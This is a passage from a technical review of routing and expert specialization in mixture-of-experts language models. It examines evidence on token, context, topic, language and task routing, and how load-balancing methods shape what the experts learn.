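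There is better evidence that neighboring tokens share experts. Jiang and colleagues measured this in three of Mixtral's layers, using eight kinds of text. If routing were random, two tokens would have the same first-choice expert 1/8 = 12.5% of the time. They would share at least one of their two experts 1 − (6/8 × 5/7) ≈ 46% of the time, where the subtracted term is the chance that both of the second token's experts are among the six the first token didn't use.

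| | Chance | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same first-choice expert | 12.5% | 14–15% | 24–28% | 20–26% |
| At least one expert in common | 46% | 45–50% | 62–67% | 45–54% |

Unequal use of the experts would also raise these numbers. If expert i takes a share pᵢ of first choices, two unrelated tokens match with probability Σ pᵢ². For that probability to reach 28%, one expert would have to take about half of all first choices, with the others splitting the rest evenly, so unequal use probably doesn't explain the middle layer. Bershatsky and Oseledets found a similar pattern in OLMoE, which reused the same expert more often than chance would predict, most often in the middle layers.

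But adjacent tokens can share experts without the router detecting position. They often belong to the same word or phrase, and attention gives them similar information about the text, so their hidden states come to resemble each other. This would explain why the effect in Mixtral is close to zero in the first layer, before attention has mixed in much context.

Many language models give a text's first token a hidden state with extremely large values, and later tokens attend heavily to it, which is why researchers call it an attention sink. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, compared hidden states and router scores for pairs of tokens in five models, and the pairs that included the first token stood out clearly. This is good evidence that the first token is unusual, but it concerns only one token per text, and Wang and colleagues didn't investigate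 what the experts that process it do.

OpenMoE also tended to drop tokens late in a text, which someone could mistake for a preference about position. Its developers capped the number of tokens each expert could process, to keep the load on their chips even. If the limit is 160 and the router selects an expert 300 times in one long text, the expert processes the first 160 tokens and drops the other 140, however well they suit it. Xue and colleagues found few dropped tokens in text like the model's training data, but many in multilingual text and conversations, where some experts filled up quickly. Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE have no such limit and normally drop nothing. When Xue and colleagues imposed one, both models began to drop late tokens too, so the cause is the capacity limit and the order of processing.

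### Why the token matters so much

Every occurrence of "bank" enters the model as the same vector. The early layers add little to that vector, so the hidden state there still mostly reflects the token. The router applies a linear function to the hidden state, which gives similar scores to similar inputs. This is enough to explain why early layers route by token, even if no expert specializes in particular words.

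Wang and colleagues made the second fact precise in what they call Proposition 1. Let xᵢ and xⱼ be the hidden states of two tokens and W the router's matrix. Let Π be a projection that keeps only the few directions in which the model's hidden states are strongest, and let I be the identity matrix, so that I − Π keeps everything else. Then

‖W xᵢ − W xⱼ‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖

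The left side is the distance between the two tokens' router scores. On the right, ‖Π(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ is the distance between their hidden states along the strong directions, and ‖WΠ‖ is the most the router can magnify a difference along those directions. The final term covers the remaining directions and is small if the hidden states vary little there. The proof splits the difference between the hidden states into these two parts, applies W to each, and uses the fact that the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. When the final term is small, two tokens whose hidden states are close along the strong directions must get similar router scores.

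Hidden states with similar router scores aren't necessarily close together. Take a layer with two experts whose rows in W are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The hidden state (2, 1, 0) gets scores of 2 and 1, and the nearby state (2.1, 1, 0) gets 2.1 and 1. But the distant state (2, 1, 50) also gets 2 and 1, because both rows have a zero in the third position. In real routers, far more of the hidden state has no effect on the scores. In each layer of DeepSeek-V3, the router's 256 rows span at most 256 of the hidden state's 7,168 dimensions.

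In the middle layers of all five models, Wang and colleagues found that pairs of tokens with similar hidden states always had similar scores, while pairs with very different hidden states could have similar or different ones. The plots therefore support the claim that similarity between hidden states is sufficient to explain similar expert use, but not the abstract's claim that it is "both necessary and sufficient". Two tokens that share an expert may have little in common, which makes it harder to infer an expert's role from the tokens it receives.

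Hidden states with similar router scores can still go to different experts. If the last selected expert scores 1.01 and the next one 1.00, a tiny change in the hidden state can swap them. The proposition also applies to any linear function, so it doesn't show whether two hidden states are similar because of the word, the grammar, the topic or something like an aim. Finding out requires experiments that change one of these and hold the others fixed.

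### The same word in different contexts

The simplest such experiment keeps the word and changes the text around it. Wang and colleagues put "apple" in an everyday context and a coding context in gpt-oss-20b. This open model from OpenAI uses four of 32 experts in each layer. The two occurrences used mostly the same experts in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. The same happened with a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts. The linear router should produce this pattern, since later hidden states contain more information from the surrounding text.

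The result contradicts Xue and colleagues' claim that context hardly matters. Wang and colleagues believe that OpenMoE hadn't had enough training, but they didn't test this. There is some reason to doubt it, because OpenMoE's preferences for "ed" and "an" barely changed over hundreds of billions of training tokens, and DeepSeek-MoE had the same pattern. The choice of tokens may also matter, since "ed" and "an" do much the same grammatical job wherever they appear, while "apple" can mean a fruit or a company.

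One word is only an illustration, but Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, ran a similar test on about 1,000 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair contained the same word, used either in the same sense or in different senses. The researchers counted the experts that the two occurrences shared in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 256 routed experts per layer, and in two versions of Mixtral. They corrected the count for chance:

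score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

With k experts selected out of N, two random selections share k²/N experts on average, which is 8²/256 = 0.25 for DeepSeek-R1 and 2²/8 = 0.5 for Mixtral. If two occurrences shared four of DeepSeek-R1's eight selected experts, the score would be (4 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25) = 0.48. If they shared one of Mixtral's two, it would be 0.33, because chance accounts for more of the overlap.

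In all three models, two uses of a word shared fewer experts when its sense differed than when it was the same. The difference was statistically clear, grew in the middle layers and was largest in DeepSeek-R1. Olson and colleagues suggest that it increases with scale, but acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1 also differs from Mixtral in its number of experts and its training. They had also asked each model to define the word, which probably made its meaning more prominent in the hidden state than in ordinary reading. Even if a router distinguishes two senses of a word, it may be responding only to the meaning of the text and not to the model's aim.

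The separation can be larger when there are more experts to choose from. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that in a model with 1,024 experts per layer, 86% of the experts selected for "bank" differed between a text about a river and one about finance. The rest mostly handled function words such as "the".

Context can also change the route of a token that has almost no meaning of its own. Ye and colleagues followed 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, recording the highest-scoring expert in each layer. The colons took visibly different routes depending on whether they introduced a list or explanation, separated hours from minutes, or declared a variable's type in Python. In gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues also grouped tokens by the readable part of their hidden states across layers 8 to 16. These groups brought together different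 words with a similar function, including words from different languages, and a sample of ten tokens from one group contained 4.3 different tokens on average. When they grouped by the unreadable part instead, the groups were mostly repeats of a single token, and the average was 1.1.

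## Checking whether routing follows topic, language or task

The text around a token can change which experts process it. That text carries information about the topic, the language and the task, and routing could depend on any of these. Developers have reported conflicting results on whether it depends on topic.

Jiang and colleagues ran parts of the Pile, a large collection of texts sorted by source, through Mixtral and counted the tokens each expert received in the first, middle and last layers. The counts for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers were very similar in all three layers. Only a set of artificially generated mathematics problems had slightly different counts, mainly in the first and last layers, and Jiang and colleagues attributed this to the set's narrow range of language.

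The OLMoE paper reports much larger differences in its model. It measures the share of each source's tokens that the router sent to each expert, which would be 12.5% if routing were even. For specialized sources such as arXiv and GitHub, many experts were far above or below that share, and one expert in the first layer received nearly 100% of the arXiv tokens. The router spread tokens from ordinary web pages, which cover all kinds of subjects, much more evenly across the experts.

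DeepSeek's evidence comes from two 16-billion-parameter test models, not from DeepSeek-V3. The company measured each expert's load on text from three of the Pile's sources, then divided it by the load the expert would have if the work were split equally. The differences between sources were larger in the model whose training allowed uneven use of the experts within a single text.

### Why the results differ

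The choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement, because OLMoE's developers applied theirs to Mixtral too and found that its experts stayed close to the even rate of 25% for every source and layer. Like Xue and colleagues, the developers suspect that Mixtral's experts started as copies of one ordinary network, which could have left them too similar to divide up the subjects. When the developers tried this method, a model trained from scratch overtook the one built from copies after about 600 billion tokens.

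The number of experts could matter too. Each of Mixtral's experts handles about a quarter of all tokens, so none could deal only with a subject that makes up 5% of the text. In DeepSeek-V3 the average routed expert handles about 3%, so its role could be narrower.

Lasy and colleagues repeated the Pile test on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. To correct for base rates, they divided each source's share of an expert's tokens by its share of the whole collection. This ratio is closely related to the OLMoE measure:

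P(source | expert) / P(source) = P(expert | source) / P(expert)

The left side is the new ratio. On the right, P(expert | source) is what OLMoE's developers calculated, and P(expert) is the expert's share of all tokens. The average expert processes 12.5% of tokens in both gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, so its ratio can be at most 1/0.125 = 8, which it would reach only if it processed every token from the source.

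Most of the ratios in gpt-oss-20b were close to 1 in each of the three layers that Lasy and colleagues plotted, though some experts were used disproportionately for particular sources, such as GitHub or arXiv. If each expert covered one source, most ratios would be near zero and a few would be very high, so the results are evidence against that kind of specialization. As Lasy and colleagues acknowledge, they don't rule out experts for subjects that cut across the Pile's sources. GitHub files, for example, cover subjects ranging from medicine to games.

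Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these findings by looking inside the experts. An expert's inner layer consists of neurons, and each neuron adds its own vector to the expert's output. Zhou and colleagues scored every neuron by how much it contributed to a given set of texts:

score = ‖w‖ × √(Σₜ [p(t) a(t)]²)

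Here w is the vector the neuron adds, a(t) is how strongly the neuron responds to token t, and p(t) is the router's weight for the expert that contains the neuron. The texts covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. For each set of texts, the researchers selected the top-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer of six models. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Random selections would share about 6%.

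For each domain, about 13–23% of a layer's experts held 66–83% of the neurons that belonged only to that domain. These experts' combined share of the routing was also higher for that domain than for the others, by 26 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 14 in OLMoE and only 4 in Qwen1.5-MoE. But the same experts contained neurons for other domains and processed tokens from those domains, so an expert can be important for medicine even though most of what it does is unrelated to medicine.

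Shared vocabulary explains part of this pattern, but probably not all of it. When Zhou and colleagues considered only tokens that occur in every domain, most of the difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained. The format of the text also mattered. Averaged over several selection rates, two samples of multiple-choice questions on the same content shared 67% of their top neurons, and two samples of free-form answers shared 61%, but a multiple-choice sample and a free-form sample shared only 35%. Some of the overlap that researchers attribute to subject may therefore come from the format of their data.

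The low figure for Qwen1.5-MoE is relevant to the explanation for Mixtral because Qwen's developers also started from an existing ordinary model. But Antoine and colleagues found that its experts differed more by part of speech than those in any of the other five models they tested. Even if copying limits specialization by subject, it doesn't seem to prevent all specialization.

### A standing committee

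Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that routers mostly rely on the same few experts, which they call a standing committee, whatever the subject. They looked for standing committees in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each token, DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses six of its 64 routed experts plus two shared ones, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of 128. Their main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains such as physics, the humanities, and business and law.

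For each question, they recorded the routing weights in every layer, normally only at the last token, and averaged them by domain. They then ranked the experts within each domain and kept those in the top k for more than 80% of the domains (at least eight of the nine). Finally, they removed any candidate that another candidate beat on both average rank and steadiness of rank. The remaining experts formed the committee.

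In OLMoE's first layer, the committee was a single expert with 21.5% of the routing weight. The other 63 experts averaged about 1.25% each, or about one-seventeenth as much.

| | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with routed experts | 16 | 26 | 48 |
| Experts in the committee | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 |
| Committee's share of routing weight | 15–44% | 20–71% | 14–67% |
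| Layers where the share exceeds half | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The committee takes the majority of the routing weight in only 15 of the 90 layers, although the abstract describes it as doing so consistently. However, the selection rule understates how many experts the domains have in common, because its last step removes experts that rank highly everywhere but slightly below the leaders. In OLMoE, two domains shared an average of about 7.5 of their top eight experts.

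A larger problem is that the measurements come from the last token. Multiple-choice prompts on any subject often end with the same word, such as "Answer", just before the model produces a letter from A to D. The hidden states at that point could be similar for reasons unrelated to how the model handles the subject. OLMoE's developers found that routing in later layers depends more on the token the model is about to predict than on the token it has just read. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick saw something similar in the late layers of gpt-oss-20b. The model used nearly identical experts while reading a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon, and the routing differed only once it began writing its answer to the question.

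Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text, where the last token varies more. They again found committees of one to four experts, which received 12–66% of the routing weight in the 14 layers they reported, so the concentration doesn't depend entirely on the multiple-choice format. But only eight of the 28 committee places on web text went to experts that were also on the MMLU committee for the same layer. That is more than the one or so expected by chance, but most of the members still changed, so committee membership depends partly on the type of text.

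Committee membership also depended on how many experts the model used per token. When the researchers set OLMoE to use six instead of eight, only 39% of the original members remained in the committee.

The evidence for what the experts do is a small case study of individual tokens. In OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, words that frame a question, such as "which" and "suppose", repeatedly went to committee members, as did "the", "a" and "in". Chemical symbols, biomedical names and financial jargon went to many different experts depending on the context. The researchers conclude that the committee handles reasoning and grammar while the other experts supply specialized knowledge. The case study best supports the claim about grammar. "Suppose" often begins a piece of reasoning, but an expert that receives the word isn't necessarily reasoning, and the scattering of technical terms over many experts may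 mean that there are no stable specialists in the technical subjects.

According to Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, two other studies agree with the committee study that a small core of experts takes most of the routing weight in every domain, while some of the other experts are sensitive to the domain. *MoE Lens* (Chaudhari et al., 2025) converted a model's intermediate states into next-token predictions to see what the experts contributed. *What Gets Activated* (Hu et al., 2026) separated "domain experts", which the router favors for one domain, from "driver experts", which have a strong causal effect on the model's output. This distinction is useful because a high routing weight doesn't by itself show that an expert has much influence on the output.

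A standing committee, meaning a group of experts that run on nearly every subject, would be weak evidence for or against subagents. Such experts aren't specialists in any one subject, but an expert might run on every subject because it has a very general aim or because it processes a common word like "the".

### One word with two meanings

Tests on whole collections of text don't show whether routers respond to meaning or to features that go with it, such as vocabulary and formatting. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* with a word-sense test, which they ran on the three models they had studied before plus DeepSeek-V2-Lite and two Llama 4 models. One pair of sentences used "carry" first for taking camping gear somewhere and then for sound traveling over water. In all six models, the two occurrences of a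 word shared fewer experts when their senses differed than when they matched.

They also ran the reverse test, keeping the sentence and changing the word. In "My last show was glorious!", they replaced "glorious" with either a near-synonym, "splendid", or a word with a different meaning, "notable". In every model, the near-synonym shared more experts with the original word than the other replacement did. Both tests gave statistically significant results (p < 0.001 for the first and p < 0.0001 for the second).

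The effects were small, however. Averaged over all layers, the researchers' chance-corrected overlap score differed by no more than about 0.06 between similar and different meanings. In DeepSeek-R1, that is 0.06 × (8 − 0.25) ≈ 0.47, or about half an expert. In Mixtral, it would be less than a tenth of an expert. Bigger models generally had larger differences, although Llama 4 Scout had a strong effect for its size. A change in meaning therefore affects routing, but most of the selected experts don't depend on it.

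### Language

Language produces the clearest differences in routing. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar and colleagues) found that routing differs by language in the early and late layers but is shared across languages in the middle. It also found that models did better in a language when their middle layers routed it more like English. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern across the layers.

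Routing in the early and late layers may separate languages for fairly simple reasons. French and Chinese texts consist mostly of different tokens, and routing in the early layers depends heavily on the token. In the late layers, the hidden state has to lead to a word in the right language. Neither case requires an expert with broad knowledge of French. In the middle layers, the hidden state depends more on meaning, which translations of a sentence share. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that tokens with similar routes in the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b included words from different languages.

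The two groups then tested whether the shared routing in the middle layers is useful. Bandarkar and colleagues identified middle-layer experts that a model often used for a task in English, and raised the router's scores for them when the model did the same task in another language. Performance improved by about 1–2%, consistently across three models, two tasks and more than 15 languages. Similar changes in other layers, or raising the scores of experts that specialized in non-English text, made performance worse. Chen and colleagues also improved performance by steering routing in the middle layers toward experts that the model uses for the dominant languages.

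These gains are modest, but they come from changing only which experts run, without any further training. The experts must already contain something that helps with the task in any language, but the router doesn't select them often enough when the text isn't in English. A model is therefore unlikely to have a separate, complete set of experts for each language. Processing seems to be language-specific mostly at the beginning and end.

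One result from Wang, Xu and colleagues' committee study doesn't fit this picture well. The study used web text in ten languages, which the researchers combined into four groups. The committees had their largest shares of the routing weight in the first layer (66%) and the second-to-last (63%), where the multilingual studies would lead us to expect the most separation. The grouping may be part of the reason, since it put English with Russian and Chinese with Hindi, and averaging would hide differences within a group. The study also covered only one model on this text and recorded only the last token.

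Even an expert that often runs on Spanish will usually have many other roles, as Lasy and colleagues point out.

### Whether the same task uses the same experts

Subject and language are properties of the text, so for experts to be subagents, routing would also have to depend on the task the model is performing. One way to check for this is to compare routing across texts that have the same purpose.

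Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick used 30 questions from a mathematics competition held in February 2025, with solutions written by 60 language models. They appear to have run all the solutions through the same three mixture-of-experts models, which makes the expert numbers comparable. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts in a layer that handled 80% of the routing. To compare two solutions, they divided the number of experts in both sets by the number in either set.

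When different models answered the same question, the routing of their solutions overlapped by about 60%, no more than when the same model answered different questions. The overlap was much higher when the same model answered the same question twice. This pattern held in every layer. The model that wrote a solution therefore affected its routing about as much as the question did, perhaps because models differ in vocabulary, layout and how much of their working they write out.

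When two solutions use the same number of experts, an overlap of 60% means they share three-quarters of them. For example, if each solution mainly uses 20 experts and they have 15 in common, 25 experts appear in total and the overlap is 15/25, or 60%. Some overlap would also occur by chance. Two random sets of 40 experts out of 64 would share 25 on average, for an overlap of 25/55, or about 45%.

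The second experiment compared the prompt with the rollout, which is the text a model generates after reading the prompt. The researchers gave Ling-mini, a mixture-of-experts model trained to follow instructions, three kinds of paired requests:

- explain two different concepts in the same style
- explain one concept in plain language and in mathematical language
- solve competition problems in different languages

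Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model read the prompts. Once it began to write, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and dropped sharply for others, and nothing in the routing of the prompts indicated which would happen. With only three pairs and one model, this shows that routing can diverge during writing, but not how often it does. Still, it is a good reason to be careful with studies that record routing only while a model reads, including most of the studies of subject and the committee study.

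Olson and colleagues studied routing within a single task, using DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning as it worked through a simulated science experiment. They analyzed it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into a small number of interpretable features. One feature was active on "Wait", "bet", "probably" and "attempt", which suggested that it was related to uncertainty and double-checking. When this feature was active, the router most often sent tokens to a small subset of experts. This is closer to routing by what the model is doing than anything in the tests on subjects. But it is a qualitative example, and the experts could be responding to expressions of doubt without doing any checking.

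These results count against a simple version of the subagent idea, in which a particular group of experts takes over whenever the model pursues a particular goal. Two correct solutions to the same question share a fairly narrow goal, but they don't use especially similar experts. The results are much weaker evidence about broader goals. All 60 models were trying to solve competition problems, so an expert that served this general aim could have run throughout every solution. It would then be part of the overlap, and the experiment couldn't distinguish it from an expert that processes digits and equals signs.

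Similar routing between prompts is also weaker evidence against goals than it appears. Suppose two prompts have 200 tokens each and differ only in the ten that specify a language. Even if those ten tokens went to completely different experts, 95% of the routing could be the same. The goal also might not affect routing until the model generates its response, when attention can retrieve the instruction from the prompt.

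A more direct test would keep the same words but change their purpose, as in the earlier example of a villain's lines about pills.

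## How load balancing affects what experts learn

When training mixture-of-experts models, developers usually push the router to use all experts about equally, because routers otherwise tend to use only a few. This pressure could weaken specialization by subject, so a finished model's routing may not show what its experts would have learned without it.

### Why routers collapse

Early in training, one expert happens to be slightly more useful than the others for a given kind of token. Training raises the router's scores for that expert, so it receives more tokens. Since experts learn only from the tokens they process, it improves faster than the rest, and training raises its scores again. This happens without any expert seeking out tokens. Eventually a few experts process most of the tokens and the others learn very little, which is called routing collapse. The vowel experiments of 1991 ended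 in a similar way.

For *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025) trained models with 32 experts per layer and counted how many the router selected at least once across 77 million tokens of held-out text. With load balancing, every expert stayed in use. Without it, routing collapsed to a smaller set of experts, and the researchers stopped those runs early. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports a partial collapse in a small model, where 165 of 512 experts ended up unused.

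Developers also balance the load to keep chips from sitting idle, apart from any effect on learning. Large models spread their experts over many chips, and the chips with less work have to wait for the busiest one. Shazeer and colleagues had to begin training with roughly equal loads, because their system could otherwise run out of memory before balancing took effect.

### The standard balancing loss

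The usual remedy is a second loss, which developers add to the next-token loss. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) still describes it as standard:

balancing loss = α N Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here N is the number of experts in the layer. For a given group of tokens, fᵢ is the share of the router's selections that went to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave that expert. The coefficient α sets the balancing strength and is usually small, such as 0.01 or 0.001.

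Suppose a layer has four experts and selects one per token, and that f and P are both (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The products of f and P for each expert sum to 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, so the loss is α × 4 × 0.52 = 2.08α. If the router used the experts evenly, every f and P would be 0.25 and the loss would be α.

Training can lower this loss only by changing P, because f is a count that a tiny change to the router usually doesn't affect. The loss multiplies each expert's probability by αNfᵢ, which is 2.8α for the busy expert in the example and 0.4α for each of the others. Training therefore moves probability away from the busy expert.

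The value of the loss can be a poor measure of balance. If the router gives every token the probabilities 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the first expert receives all the tokens, but the loss is only 1.04α. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that when the average probabilities are exactly equal, the loss is the same however unevenly the tokens are divided, and concludes that the loss then fails to push toward balance. That conclusion seems too strong, because the busy expert's probability would still have the largest multiplier, so training would lower that probability.

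In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried values of α from 0 to 0.01. Small values led to collapse, while large ones kept the load even but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The balancing loss penalizes uneven load even when the busy expert is the best one for a token, so it can work against the next-token loss.

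### Balancing over small and large batches

The effect of the loss also depends on which tokens are used to compute f and P. Suppose the four-expert layer has specialized perfectly, with experts 1 and 2 splitting all the code evenly and experts 3 and 4 splitting all the prose evenly. On a batch that is half code and half prose, every f and P is 0.25 and the loss is α, the same as for even use. On a batch of only code, f and P are both (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and the loss is 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) × α = 2α. A batch of only prose also gives 2α. On these single-type batches, the loss penalizes perfect specialization almost as much as it penalizes the lopsided router above (2.08α), and training can reduce the penalty only by sending some code to the prose experts and some prose to the code experts.

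In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that most training software creates this situation. Each chip or group of chips processes a batch of only a few sequences, often from a single source, and calculates the loss on that batch alone. The researchers instead combined the counts f from many of these batches before calculating the loss. This requires little communication, because each layer has only one count per expert. They then compared models trained with load balanced across different numbers of sequences.

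| Model size | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | Score on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 13.6 → 15.3 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 21.3 → 25.4 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

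Balancing load over large batches instead of small ones lowered perplexity by between 1.4% and 3% and made specialization by subject much clearer. With small-batch balancing, no expert had a selection frequency above 0.15 on code, mathematics or English literature, and most experts had about the same frequency on literature. With large-batch balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Three kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most often selected experts, and few of these were among the most often selected for code. Qiu and colleagues measured only how often the router selected each expert, so the results don't show that the experts' computations also became more specialized.

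A larger batch contains more tokens and more varied ones, and either could explain the improvement. To separate the two, the researchers calculated f from only as many tokens as a small batch contains, sampled at random from the large batch. The 3.4-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 8.041, almost the same as with the full large batch, so variety accounts for nearly all of the benefit.

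Large-batch balancing also helped more the earlier it began. In one set of runs, perplexity was 7.383 with small-batch balancing throughout and 7.199 with large-batch balancing throughout. Switching from small-batch to large-batch balancing after a tenth of the training gave 7.283, a little more than half of the possible gain, and later switches gained less. This fits the earlier evidence that much of a model's routing settles early.

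Qiu and colleagues suggest that small-batch balancing partly explains why studies of earlier models mostly found routing by token rather than by subject. "ST-MoE" gives a similar explanation for its model's lack of language experts. This explanation could also apply to Mixtral, but testing that would require retraining the model with different balancing.

Large-batch balancing slows training because the load within each small batch can be uneven. Training steps were 5.8% slower for the 43-billion-parameter model. Adding back a weak small-batch loss reduced the slowdown to 2.6%, but perplexity rose from 5.779 to 5.795. Developers may therefore accept slightly less specialization to train faster.

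### Balancing with a bias

Wang, Gao and colleagues proposed a method that needs no second loss, and DeepSeek-V3 uses it as its main form of balancing. Each expert has an extra number, its bias, which the training software adjusts directly:

1. Every bias starts at zero.
2. For each token, the router adds the biases to the experts' scores and selects the k experts with the highest totals.
3. The layer weights the selected experts' outputs by their original scores, without the biases.
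4. After each batch, the software counts how many tokens each expert received. It subtracts a small fixed amount, such as 0.001, from the bias of every expert that was above the average and adds the same amount for every expert below it.

For example, suppose a token gives expert 1 a score of 0.600 and expert 2 a score of 0.550, and the layer selects one expert. If expert 1 is overloaded and expert 2 underloaded for 26 batches in a row, their biases reach −0.026 and +0.026. Adding the biases to the scores gives 0.574 and 0.576, so the layer sends the token to expert 2, but it still uses the original 0.550 to weight expert 2's output.

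In a model with a billion parameters, this method reached a perplexity of 9.50, compared with 9.56 for the standard loss. Averaged across layers, the busiest expert's load was 4% above an even share, down from 72%. Results were similar for a model three times as large.

The biases depend only on previous batches so that routing doesn't leak information about later tokens. Such leaks can happen with another method, expert choice, which assigns each expert a fixed number of the tokens that score highest for it. Despite its name, the method only ranks the same kind of scores by expert instead of by token. It balances the load perfectly, but whether an expert gets a token can depend on later tokens in the text, which a language model is supposed to predict. Wang, Gao and colleagues calculated that a model with nine such layers could leak more than 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next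 token.

DeepSeek-V3 still has a weak balancing loss on each sequence, with α = 0.0001. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* cites this loss to correct the common claim that the model has none. DeepSeek updated the biases in steps of 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion training tokens and froze them for the last 500 billion.

The bias method seems to help mostly because it balances over a larger set of tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares three models with a billion parameters each. The model trained with a balancing loss on each sequence had a validation loss of 2.258, while the models trained with the bias method and with a standard balancing loss over the whole batch both had 2.253. Qiu and colleagues also found that the bias method did worse when they updated the biases from only four sequences instead of 512, with a perplexity of 8.521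 compared with 8.080.

### Why balancing cancels what tokens share

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a mathematical account of how balancing can remove specialization. Their Proposition 2 treats each token's hidden state as the sum of a part μ that all the tokens share and a part ξₜ that differs between tokens and averages to zero:

xₜ = μ + ξₜ

They replace the standard balancing loss with a simpler one, the squared distance between the average router probabilities over T tokens and an even split among N experts:

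‖(1/T) Σₜ softmax(W xₜ) − 1/N‖²

If the scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, so each expert's probability is about 1/N, plus 1/N times the difference between its score and the average score. Averaging over the tokens cancels the contributions of ξₜ and leaves only the contribution of μ. The loss can therefore be close to zero only if Wμ is about the same for every expert. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the selection nor the softmax weights, so the shared part no longer affects routing.

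If the shared part adds 0.3 to expert 1's score and 0.1 to expert 2's score for every token, expert 1 always has an advantage of 0.2. Balancing changes the router's matrix until the shared part adds the same amount to both scores, perhaps 0.2. The selection then depends only on what differs between the tokens.

In a small batch of code, whatever marks the tokens as code is part of μ, so balancing pushes the router to ignore it. In a large mixed batch, the same information varies between tokens and can still guide routing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest this might explain Qiu and colleagues' results, though they trained no models to test it. They expect real routers to show the effect only partly, because the next-token loss also trains the router.

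In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, the hidden states of different tokens become more alike in deeper layers. After layer 11, the router's outputs don't show the same increase in similarity, and the router responds less to the direction the tokens share than to the next strongest directions. Trinity-Mini-Base, which was trained without such a loss, shows no sign that its router suppresses the shared direction.

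The comparison is weak evidence about balancing because the two models also used different optimizers (the algorithms that update parameters during training). Trinity's hidden states also don't become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress. The researchers found the same contrast between DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, which share an architecture but also differ in both optimizer and balancing. If balancing is the cause, this may be because a bias can offset an advantage that applies to every token, so the router's matrix doesn't have to change.

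### Training for more specialization

*Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a third loss to increase specialization directly. This loss is lower when the router sends different subjects to different experts. For each subject in a batch, the method averages the router's probabilities over all the subject's text. It then compares every pair of subjects using the Jensen–Shannon divergence D, which is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for distributions with no experts in common. The loss is the average of −log D over the pairs, so it is very high when two subjects have nearly the same routing.

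In the earlier example, a router that sends code to experts 1 and 2 and prose to experts 3 and 4 has the same balancing loss on a large mixed batch as a router that spreads both over all four experts. But D is 0.69 for the first router and 0 for the second, so the new loss favors the first, and the load can still stay even.

Li and colleagues trained models of up to 15 billion parameters on English, Chinese and mathematical text. The largest model's average score on seven tests rose from 35.59 without subject labels to 36.34 with three labels and 36.65 with 49. The gain is small, and six of the standard model's seven scores were between 28 and 35 on multiple-choice tests where guessing gets about 25. The method also requires people or classifiers to label the text by subject. The results show that training can make experts specialize more by subject with no apparent loss in performance, but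 not that they would specialize this way without the labels.

Omi and colleagues use a loss that pushes the experts' rows in the router's matrix to be perpendicular to each other and of equal length, so that similar tokens get similar scores throughout training. This prevented collapse, even though the loss doesn't measure how often the router uses each expert. In their larger model, perplexity was 8.304, compared with 8.517 with the standard loss, and training needed about 36% fewer tokens to reach the same loss.

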